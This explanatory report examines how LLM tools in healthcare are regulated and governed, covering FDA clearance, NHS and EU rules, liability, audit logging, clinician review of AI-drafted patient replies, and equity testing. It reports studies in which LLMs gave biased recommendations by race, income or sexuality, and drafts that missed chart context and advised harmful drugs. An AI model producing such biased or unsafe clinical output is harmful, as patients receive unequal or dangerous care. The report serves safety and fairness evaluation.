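In December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The company bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing LLMs. Patients report their blood sugar by voice or text and receive insulin instructions. The language model handles only the conversation, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's clinician.

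UpDoc's developer used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists usability studies, software tests and risk analysis as evidence, and marks clinical studies "not applicable". It also includes a plan for later changes, which requires modified software to pass every automated test and make no errors when converting units.

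These are performance requirements, and developers can meet them because a calculation has one right answer. But the summary doesn't mention an LLM or include a figure for how often the app misunderstands patients. If someone says "fifteen" and the app records "fifty", the algorithm will calculate correctly from the wrong number. The design does remove the serious risk of the language model making up a dose.

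In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA proposed judging risk by both how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA's examples include suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy, which is low-risk, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department, which is high-risk, although both outputs are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive.

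Developers would then test the finished product as well as the underlying model. The ten proposed test areas include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, calculating doses, and performing well across groups of patients. Another area covers repeated runs and reworded questions, which could reveal the kind of inconsistency that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured. Developers would next confirm the results in more realistic conditions, perhaps by running the software on past cases, running it in the background without showing clinicians its output, or conducting a prospective study.

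FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers and has long lobbied for this approach, argues that a premarket study tests only one fixed version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is a strong argument for monitoring but a weaker one for reducing premarket testing, because the first patients would then face errors that a study might have found.

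Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA would make this trade, since the agency has suggested similar ones before and been reluctant to follow through. She also points out that the proposal doesn't explain how developers should derive the requirements behind their pass marks. This is a serious gap, because a test score can't support a decision without a justified pass mark.

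None of this is binding yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. Even if FDA adopts the tests, they may not apply to the drafting tool, because AI agents for documentation and patient outreach may not be devices, according to the FDA paper.

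### Safety cases in the NHS

NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, from April 2025, covers tools that listen to a consultation and write it up. It relies on two clinical safety standards that are mandatory for health software in the NHS in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that introduces the product. Each has to do the following:

1. Appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in managing risk.
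2. Record in a hazard log what could go wrong, why it might happen and how it could harm patients.
3. Choose measures to reduce each risk, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. Set out the argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report.

A hazard log handles the ulcer problem much better than TREGAI's form. The hazard is a draft that recommends a drug the patient shouldn't take, and the cause is that the model receives only the latest note. The team then has to write down a measure that reduces the risk, such as sending the model the full list of past diagnoses, rather than just record that they discussed it. However, the organisation's own safety officer approves the result, so a weak measure such as "clinicians will read every draft" might still be accepted.

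NHS England also differs from FDA on which software counts as a medical device. Under its guidance, a scribe that only transcribes speech is probably not a device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. The manufacturer must then register it with the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. For devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, manufacturers declare compliance themselves.

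### The EU's two sets of rules

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation classifies devices by risk, and the AI Act adds duties for AI that it defines as high-risk. Armoundas and Singh explain that AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do these assessments. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need this assessment, and a classification rule, Rule 11, puts most medical AI software in one of those classes.

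For high-risk AI, the Act requires developers to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of their data and keep technical documentation. They must also build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any logs they control. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number, and developers must state the level in the instructions.

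Under the original Act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028, and lawmakers took up the changes in 2026. Developers should take the date from the amended Act, since many guides still give the old one. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so developers can't postpone the notified body's assessment by waiting for the AI Act.

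### Mostly processes and documents

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who checks? | Main kinds of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance | No | Nobody, unless a government adopts it | Process |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | No | The hospital | Process |
| Joint Commission certification | Only hospitals that choose to apply | The Joint Commission | Process and document |
| US decision-support exclusion | The law does; FDA's guidance does not | The developer at first, though FDA can disagree | Product feature and document |
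| FDA clearance | Yes, for devices that need it | FDA | Document, product feature and some measured performance |
| NHS England's safety standards | Yes, in the NHS in England | The manufacturer's and hospital's own safety officers | Document and process |
| EU device and AI rules | Yes, with the AI duties phased in | A notified body for class IIa and above | Document, process and product feature |

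The voluntary instruments mostly require processes, while the binding ones rely more on documents. Requirements for measured performance are the rarest, partly because an error limit needs a defined task, an agreed test and a judgement about how many errors are tolerable. An authority can write one monitoring rule that suits every tool, but an error limit set for drafted replies would be useless for a tool that summarises scans.

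A hospital can set its own error limit without waiting for an authority to set one. For example, its contract with the supplier could let the hospital suspend drafts about medication if clinicians find a dangerous error in more than one of 200 sampled replies. The exact number would be debatable, but both sides would know in advance what counts as failure.

### The drafting tool in three places

How the rules apply depends on what the tool drafts and whether a clinician reviews it. The table shows how they would probably apply to three versions of the tool.

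| Version of the tool | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies about forms and appointments | Not a device | Not a device, but the NHS safety standards still apply | Not a device, so the AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices don't apply |
| Drafts medical advice that a clinician reviews | Outside FDA enforcement if it meets the criteria for decision support | Probably a device, and needs a safety case from both supplier and hospital | Probably a device in class IIa or above, and therefore high-risk AI |
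| Sends medical advice directly to patients | A device, though FDA may not enforce its rules for some low-risk uses | A device, with a stronger safety case needed because no clinician checks the advice | A device, possibly in a higher class |

The middle row shows the biggest difference. In the United States, a tool can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to check its draft. In the EU, software that provides information for treatment decisions usually falls under Rule 11 even when a clinician makes the final decision. A supplier could therefore sell a product in Wisconsin without FDA review but need a notified body's approval to sell the same product in Germany.

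Small changes to the software can also move it from one row to another. If the supplier let patients attach a photograph of a rash and the model analysed it, the tool would fail FDA's first criterion, even with a clinician reading every reply. If a hospital switched on automatic sending for simple medication questions, the tool would start giving recommendations to patients. Those messages would also fall outside the exemption in California's disclosure law for messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier to announce new features before they go live, and check the tool's legal status each time.

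## Who answers for an error, and what must be built so that they can?

Suppose the patient with the old stomach ulcer follows an AI-drafted reply, takes ibuprofen and ends up in hospital with a bleed. Accountability for that error can mean having to explain it, fix its cause or pay for the harm, and different people may have to do each. The clinician can explain why she sent the reply, but probably not why the model never received the older note. Only the people who maintain the software can change it to send the model more notes. A court might order someone else to pay for the harm, or it might not order anyone to pay.

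TREGAI defines accountability in a single row that covers both responsibility and legal liability, so it is easy to settle one and forget the other. For example, an insurer could compensate this patient while the software continued to read only one note.

### Who should pay?

A patient who sues in the United States generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it (usually through negligence), that they were injured, and that the breach caused the injury. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* says it is unsettled whether a developer owes patients any duty when a clinician checks the output. It also notes that few negligent injuries become claims and that there was little evidence of claims over software.

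For now, clinicians seem to carry most of the risk. An expert quoted by Medical Economics (2025) believes that physicians "bear the biggest risk", although hospitals are also exposed if they fail to test a tool, train staff or audit its use. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

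The AMA wants to change this. It has long held that developers of autonomous AI, not physicians, should be liable for its errors, and it set out a fuller position in three steps in late 2026:

- On 13 October, Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reported its framework for AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The AMA's view is that an agent should get clinical authority only as evidence supports it.
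- On 29 October it published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the argument: physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.
- In the second week of November it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. Hospitals, insurers or vendors that require the use of a particular product would answer for its errors.

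The AMA represents physicians, so its conclusion isn't surprising, but part of its argument is hard to dismiss. Bettelheim reports the AMA's example of an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check the data the system used.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, places much more responsibility on the physician. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told Law360 that the federation's principles would make the physician solely liable. That is an opponent's description, but Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians. Cohen would put some liability on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly, and he also pointed to developers.

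Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard for a hospital to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has asked FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If hospitals leave monitoring to vendors and vendors resist doing more of it, there may be little evidence of fault when an error occurs.

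Ehrenfeld's rule was that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm, which is more useful than choosing one party for every case. The drafting tool's supplier is best placed to fix a program that leaves out older notes. The hospital is best placed to decide whether the tool should draft medication advice at all. If a patient writes "I'm allergic to penicillin" and the clinician sends a draft recommending amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the clinician could have caught the error by reading the message.

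The AMA's proposed shield depends heavily on the words "as intended". If a supplier instructs clinicians to verify every fact in every draft, a clinician who misses an error arguably hasn't used the tool as intended and so loses the protection. Legislators would need to ask whether a clinician with a full inbox can follow those instructions.

### Controls that make an answer possible

None of these parties can explain or repair an error without records and someone with authority to act on them. In *From principles to practice*, Ko (2026) argues for putting controls where a clinical AI service produces and communicates its output, and where people can observe and audit them. For the drafting tool, that would mean at least six controls.

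The AMA advises health systems to establish executive accountability before they introduce AI. An executive may be too removed from a tool's daily use to notice a fault, so the hospital also needs one named person for each tool, with a deputy, who receives error reports and can switch the tool off. This role should be covered on weekends too, and it can't be left to the committee that sets policy, because a committee can't respond to each report as it arrives.

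The software should log every draft it writes at the time, because running the prompt again later could easily produce a different, harmless draft.

| If this is missing from the log | An investigator can't tell |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including everything taken from the chart | Whether the model ignored the ulcer or never received it |
| The model version, prompt version and settings | Whether the fault began with an update, and which other drafts came from the same version |
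| The draft, exactly as the model wrote it | Whether the model or the clinician introduced the ibuprofen |
| The clinician's edits and the final reply | What the patient actually read, and whether the clinician deleted a warning |
| Who opened the draft, and the times of opening and sending | Whom to ask, and whether there was time to read it |

With the whole record, an investigator could explain the ulcer case in perhaps an hour. She would see that the prompt omitted the ulcer, the draft recommended ibuprofen, and the final reply matched the draft. She could then search for other patients whose older notes mention an ulcer and who received similar advice. This search may matter more than explaining the first case, since a faulty program can repeat one mistake across thousands of patients.

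Logs contain patients' data, so the hospital must restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them. Managers could also use the logged times to discipline slow clinicians or blame fast ones, and staff who expect this have a reason to leave a draft open while they do something else. The hospital should decide in advance who may see individual clinicians' times and for what purpose.

**Version pinning** means that the tool keeps using one specified version of the model until the hospital agrees to a change. The prompt and the rules for selecting notes need version numbers too, because changing either can change the drafts even if the model stays the same. Before accepting a new version, the hospital can run a fixed set of old messages through it, several times each, and compare the errors. Armoundas and Singh recommend being able to go back to the previous version for high-risk functions.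 They also distinguish a plan for changes to the product from a plan for changes in its use. The second would apply if a hospital bought the tool for appointment queries and later turned it on for medication questions.

A supplier may retire even a pinned model for security or commercial reasons, so the contract should set a notice period long enough for the hospital to test the replacement.

The tool needs a stop procedure that also removes drafts already waiting in inboxes, and someone has to know how to use it. It helps if the owner can stop only the medication drafts, because an owner who has to turn off everything, including harmless drafts about school forms, will probably hesitate longer.

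**Incident reporting.** A thumbs-down button like UW Health's can't collect the errors that clinicians don't notice, which are the ones that reach patients. Armoundas and Singh recommend reporting systems for manufacturers, clinicians and patients, a central registry of errors, and local boards that decide what went wrong, including whether the fault lay in the product or in how the site introduced it. A patient who replies "but I had an ulcer in 2019" has reported an incident, even if the clinic doesn't call it one, and the hospital needs a way for whoever reads the reply to send it to the tool's owner.

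Each report needs a deadline and a recorded decision, because reporting a fault doesn't fix it. Other hospitals can then use earlier voluntary reports, such as those the Joint Commission encourages, to look for the same fault.

Medical Economics notes that a contract may determine who pays long before a case reaches court. Many contracts include an indemnification clause, in which one side promises to cover certain losses of the other. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October brief criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026) suggests that clinicians, most of whom click past a vendor's terms of service, should read them as a list of the checks, documentation and supervision the vendor expects from clinicians.

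A term such as "the user will independently verify all output" gives a hospital more work as well as more legal risk. The hospital can ask the vendor to share the risk instead. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes contracts in which the vendor guarantees that it has validated the model on diverse data and covers the provider's losses if it hasn't. For investigating errors, the more valuable terms give the hospital access to the full log, notice of every change, and help from the vendor's engineers within a fixed number of days. Without them, a hospital could win compensation and still not know what to repair. These terms matter particularly in the United States, where a drafting tool may fall outside device regulation, in which case no regulator will ask for the log.

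### Does human review catch the errors?

For most suppliers and hospitals, the main safeguard is that a clinician reads each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, each physician handled 18 patient messages that came with AI-generated drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them before sending.

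*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians (65–75%) failed to deal adequately with the errors in the drafts. These were factual inaccuracies or omissions that could harm a patient. Physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

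If 7 to 9 physicians sent a faulty draft unedited and 13 to 15 left its error in place, then at least four edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counts edits as proof of review would record them as careful reviewers.

The study has real limits:

- It included only 20 physicians from one hospital system. If 14 of 20 miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.
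- There were only four faulty drafts, and other errors may be easier or harder to spot.
- Nobody's health was at stake, so physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work. On the other hand, they had errors in 22% of their drafts. If real errors are much rarer, clinicians may stop expecting them and miss more.
- The design doesn't show how many mistakes the same physicians would make when writing replies without AI, so it can't show whether the tool makes care more or less safe overall.

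No later study appears to have repeated this test with real patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study of the drafts themselves, which analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians and built a tool to compare AI-generated replies with real ones. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. If correcting a draft properly takes as long as writing a reply, a clinician saves time only by correcting less, which suggests one reason reviewers might miss errors. These findings don't measure how many errors reviewers catch.

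### How many errors get through?

A rough estimate needs three numbers:

harmful errors reaching patients = drafts × error rate × share that reviewers miss

If 2% of 10,000 drafts each contained a harmful error, reviewers would miss 140 of the 200 errors at a 70% miss rate, the middle of Biro's range. They would miss 130 at 65% and 150 at 75%. Across the wider range of 48–85%, they would miss 96 to 170.

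The 2% is hypothetical, and the formula assumes that clinicians use every draft. At UW Health, clinicians used 35.8% of drafts after the second group joined. If errors were as common in those drafts as in the rest, the estimate would fall to about 50. It could fall further if clinicians tend to discard the worst drafts, though a clinician who rejects a draft may still carry over a false fact from it.

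Because the formula multiplies the error rate by the miss rate, halving either one cuts the number of harmful errors from 140 to 70. If a hospital wanted no more than 20 harmful errors in 10,000 drafts and its tool had a 2% error rate, its reviewers could miss no more than 10% of errors. Nothing in Biro's results suggests that asking physicians to be careful would lower the miss rate that far.

If a second reviewer also misses 70% of errors, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both miss 49% and 98 errors still get through. The actual number is probably higher, because the same convincing sentence can fool both people, and the second may relax because the first has already approved the draft. A second AI model could check drafts more cheaply, but *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that models tend to adopt the view of the most recent authoritative input instead of reasoning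 independently. A checking model should therefore compare the draft's claims with the chart without seeing that a clinician has approved them.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone" in automated systems, where the person nearest the machine takes the blame for an error, even though they often had little control over what the machine did. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

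Review of AI drafts could work in the same way. A hospital might tell its regulator that a clinician checks everything, and the supplier might say the same in its licence, while the clinician gets forty drafts between appointments. If a patient is harmed, the hospital and the supplier can both blame the clinician who pressed "send". *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls "human-in-the-loop" a compliance phrase that appears in healthcare policies and vendor contracts, and that description seems fair for a tool with a 70% miss rate.

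The comparison doesn't excuse every clinician. A doctor answering a portal message usually has more time than a pilot in an emergency, and can always delete the draft. Blaming her is reasonable if she could have seen the error with the information and time she had. She could have in the amoxicillin case, but in the ulcer case she would have had to search years of notes to check a draft that was supposed to save her time.

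Bitterman, a researcher at Mass General Brigham, considers human review essential but not a complete solution, and warns that clinicians could miss more errors as they come to rely on LLMs. Trials of AI-assisted diagnosis have tested that tendency in more detail. Several changes would give a reviewer of drafts a better chance:

- *Show what the draft rests on.* Each medical claim can link to the chart entry behind it, and a claim with no entry can appear in a different colour. The reviewer can then spend her time on the few sentences most likely to be wrong.
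- *Schedule the time.* If a proper check takes 90 seconds, forty drafts take an hour. A hospital that doesn't put this hour in the clinician's day hasn't really paid for the control that it relies on.
- *Make refusal easy.* Clinicians should be able to turn off drafts for a type of message without asking permission or hurting their productivity figures.
- *Measure the misses.* Staff can add drafts with known errors to a practice inbox and count how many clinicians correct. Planting them in the real inbox would give a more realistic result, but only if the software reliably blocks them from reaching patients.

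### A requirement and a failing test

To make accountability concrete for the drafting tool, a hospital could set two requirements. First, for any AI-drafted reply sent in the past two years, the named owner must be able to produce the complete log record within one working day, find other patients affected by the same fault, and stop that type of draft within an hour. Second, clinicians must miss no more than 10% of harmful errors in planted-error tests. The 10% comes from the target of 20 errors in 10,000 drafts, so a hospital with a different target or error rate should calculate its own.

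An auditor who doesn't work for the supplier or the tool's owner can test it twice a year:

1. She picks 30 sent replies at random, including some from before the last model update, and asks for their records. The tool fails if any record lacks the prompt, versions, draft, edits, final reply, reviewer or times.
2. She reports an invented fault, such as drafts that ignore old ulcers, on an ordinary weekend. The tool fails if the owner can't list the patients at risk by the end of the next working day, or if new medication drafts still appear an hour after the report.
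3. She puts 100 drafts with harmful errors among several thousand sound ones in a practice inbox, spread across the clinicians who use the tool. It fails if more than 10 errors remain in the replies they try to send.

A hospital that fails the third part can't rely on clinicians' review for those messages. It should stop drafting them until the supplier has lowered the error rate or a redesigned review passes the test.

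## How is equity turned into a test that a tool can fail?

A tool can stay within a hospital's limit on harmful errors while putting one group of patients at much higher risk. Suppose the drafting tool writes 10,000 replies, 1,000 of them to patients who write in Spanish, and 2% of all replies contain a harmful error. The error rate could be 6.5% for the patients who write in Spanish and 1.5% for everyone else, and the total would still be 200 errors. To detect this, the hospital has to decide what should be equal across groups and then compare them.

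### Four things that could be equal

TREGAI's definition of equity leaves the standard of fairness open. A hospital could reasonably choose any of these:

| Standard | What it means for the drafting tool | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal output for equal facts | Patients with the same message and chart get the same advice | Changing only the name turns "come in today" into "wait and see" |
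| Equal error rates | Drafts are wrong equally often in every group | Harmful errors in 2% of drafts to English speakers and 4% to Spanish speakers |
| Equal access | Everyone who could benefit from faster answers gets them | Portal users get answers sooner, while people who phone wait longer |
| Equal outcomes | Patients' health benefits equally | Emergency admissions fall in every group but one |

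*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of health equity as the absence of "unfair, avoidable or remediable differences in health status" between groups, which belongs in the last row. Outcomes matter most to patients, but they also depend on housing, income and the rest of a patient's care, so a bad result may have little to do with the tool. Failures in the other rows are easier to trace to the software or the hospital's routine.

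These standards can conflict. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have had a stomach ulcer. The charts list the ulcer for 95 patients in group A but only 80 in group B, whose members have changed clinics more often. The tool warns against ibuprofen whenever the chart lists an ulcer, so identical charts produce identical advice. But it fails to warn 5% of these patients in group A and 20% in group B. With these charts, it could equalise the two rates only by treating identical charts differently, for example by adding "Have you ever had an ulcer?" to drafts for group B alone.

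The hospital could avoid this conflict by asking everyone the question, since patients usually know the answer, but that isn't always possible. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes an algorithm that predicted disease risk partly from family history, which was less complete for Black participants. The algorithm underestimated their risk when it ignored race. Adding race made its predictions fit the actual risks better, and the share of Black people in the high-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. A strict rule that equal facts must produce equal output would have forbidden this correction.

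### When the data measure the wrong thing

A tool can also pass a test of equal error rates because the testers measured the wrong thing. The best-known case predates LLMs in the clinic. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Removing that gap would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

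The algorithm predicted healthcare costs and used them as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than equally sick White patients. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a check of its accuracy by race would have found nothing wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* credits Obermeyer and colleagues with showing that a more direct measure of medical need made the selection more accurate and fairer.

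A hospital could repeat this mistake by using the number of edits to measure the quality of drafts. If clinicians at an overloaded clinic in a poor district make fewer edits because they have less time, that clinic's drafts will look better than other clinics' drafts. Reviewers have to check the drafts against the full chart and count the errors.

### Changing only who the patient is

Counterfactual testing checks whether a tool gives the same answer when the facts of a case are the same. The tester copies a case, changes only the patient's stated identity and compares the answers. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, swapped the patient's gender and first name but kept the complaint, vital signs, history, medicines and allergies. It also swapped the gender alone and the name alone, which helps show whether gender or name changes the answer.

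Testing each group with a single name can give a misleading result. Young and Matthews (2026) used two names for each group in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* One model, Gemma 3, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but nearly all of that gap came from one of the two White male names. The average difference was 0.133 points on a scale of 0 to 10 against "Greg Baker" and 0.010 against "Todd Walsh." If they had used only "Greg Baker" for White men, they might have concluded that the model underrates White men's pain.

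Random variation is a bigger problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to a question changed 20.3% of answers, although the clinical facts stayed the same. Some models change their answers about as often when the same question is repeated. Across six models, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that identical runs disagreed 2.5% to 23.7% of the time.

Nor does a change rate within that range show that a model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive a simple formula for yes-or-no decisions:

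expected share of pairs that differ = average disagreement between identical runs + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends an urgent visit in 50% of runs with one identity and 60% of runs with another. Two runs with the same identity disagree 50% of the time for the first identity and 48% for the second, an average of 49%. Two runs with different identities disagree 50% of the time. The extra disagreement is the square of the difference in recommendation rates, so a ten-point bias adds only one percentage point of disagreement, which a tester would probably miss.

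The tester should therefore look at the direction of the changes. If 50 pairs differ, an unbiased tool should disfavor each group in about 25 of them, and a split of 40 to 10 would be strong evidence of bias. This test can still miss biases that cancel out, such as too little urgency for women with chest pain and too much for women with headaches, so the tester should also check the results by type of case.

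Free-text answers also need human judges. Pfohl and colleagues built EquityMedQA, an earlier collection of 4,619 examples in seven datasets, most of them meant to provoke biased answers. Raters looked for six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to correct a prejudiced premise. Some questions came in pairs that differed only in identity or context. When raters judged answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of the human-written pairs and health equity experts reported it in 18.3%.

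The choice of raters can decide whether a tool passes. On one mixed set of questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22.0%. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it, so a hospital with a single reviewer would probably have passed that answer.

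### What researchers have found in LLMs

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further tests for low-income patients. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that mental health assessments increased about six- to sevenfold for LGBTQIA+ patients and that the patterns held across all nine models.

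Prompting with better instructions reduced bias in only 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5, a newer model, with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 flagged patients with several LGBTQIA+ labels for mental health screening every time, compared with 41–73% of the time for comparable groups with GPT-4o.

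The results on pain treatment look different. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 56 cases. None of their 1,386 comparisons by race and sex showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. On the 50 clinician-written cases, they could rule out an average difference in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point. They couldn't bound differences in opioid decisions as tightly. Their earlier triage audit found that swapping gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers in five commercial models, so the reassuring result on pain may not extend to other decisions.

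Both sets of findings can be right. The largest effects in Omar's study involved mental health, and many of its labels described income, housing or sexuality, which Young and Matthews didn't test. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports a similar pattern in OpenEvidence, an LLM tool that draws on medical literature. The tool gave consistent advice on triage, tests and treatment across 20 labels, but its advice on mental health screening differed sharply. Perhaps a label matters more when the model has no clear clinical rule to follow. If so, a hospital could reduce these differences by giving the drafting tool explicit criteria for suggesting an urgent visit or a mental health referral.

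A tool can treat every group the same and still give bad answers. In the pain study, the smallest Llama model gave the same pain rating for every identity on six of the cases. On the other 50, it chose the high opioid dose in more than 90% of its answers, although the clinician's reference answer was always the low dose. A higher dose may be right for some of those patients, but equal error rates across groups aren't enough reason for a hospital to buy a tool.

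The drafting tool also reads patients' own messages, and their wording can affect its answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs and ten physicians decide whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority decision in 91.7% of the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points when the researchers made the patient's language more emotional or colloquial.

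Another analysis included only cases where the physicians' verdict stayed the same after such rewrites or a change of gender. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while individual physicians gained 0.8. An LLM wrote the rewrites, so the effect of real patients' writing styles may differ. Still, a tool that never receives a patient's race could treat groups differently because of how their members write.

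A tool can give different groups of patients the same advice in different wording. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, simulated patients of different sexes, ages and ethnicities asking the same medical questions and found systematic differences in the language of the answers. Reviewers of drafts should therefore check whether each group can understand the answer it gets, as well as whether the advice is medically correct.

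There is much less evidence about how tools perform in patients' own languages. Bellibatlu and colleagues' test software includes a label for patients with limited English, but they haven't yet estimated its effect. That estimate still wouldn't show how a tool responds to a message written in another language, such as Vietnamese.

### When a difference is justified

It is sometimes medically appropriate to treat patients from different groups differently. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded pregnancy-related cases and testicular, ovarian, prostate and cervical complaints, because swapping the patient's gender in them would make no clinical sense. Pfohl and colleagues had raters judge whether the ideal answers to a pair of questions should differ.

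Bellibatlu and colleagues go further by listing before the test which differences are clinically defensible, and in which direction. Listing them beforehand matters because clinicians can usually think of a medical reason for a difference once they have seen it. The direction matters too, since a reason to suggest more tests for one group doesn't justify suggesting fewer.

The list needs sources and review dates because recommendations change. Older formulas for kidney function adjusted the result for race, but the newer recommended ones don't, so a draft based on an old formula might have passed a few years ago and should fail now.

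It also helps to check whether a more direct fact is available. A higher average rate of depression among LGBTQIA+ people could be a reason to offer them screening at a routine check-up, but it's a poor reason for GPT-5 to flag every such patient for mental health in an emergency department. The patient's symptoms are a better guide. In the family history example, race was useful only because a better fact was missing, and the long-term solution is to collect that fact.

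### How many drafts does a comparison need?

Suppose a hospital wants to tell a 2% rate of harmful errors in one group from a 4% rate in another. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The standard formula gives the number of drafts per group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Two groups need about 2,280 drafts in total, with roughly 23 errors expected in one group and 46 in the other. At 90 seconds a draft, reviewing them takes 57 hours. Comparing each of four groups with a fifth raises the chance of a false alarm, and a simple correction for this raises the number needed to about 1,620 drafts per group.

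Published evaluations can be far smaller. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) used 51 messages to compare Epic's drafts with those of two LLM systems that a hospital managed itself. Clinicians rated the hospital's systems higher, mostly for completeness and empathy. But at a 2% rate of harmful errors, a reviewer would expect about one in 51 drafts, which is too few to compare groups.

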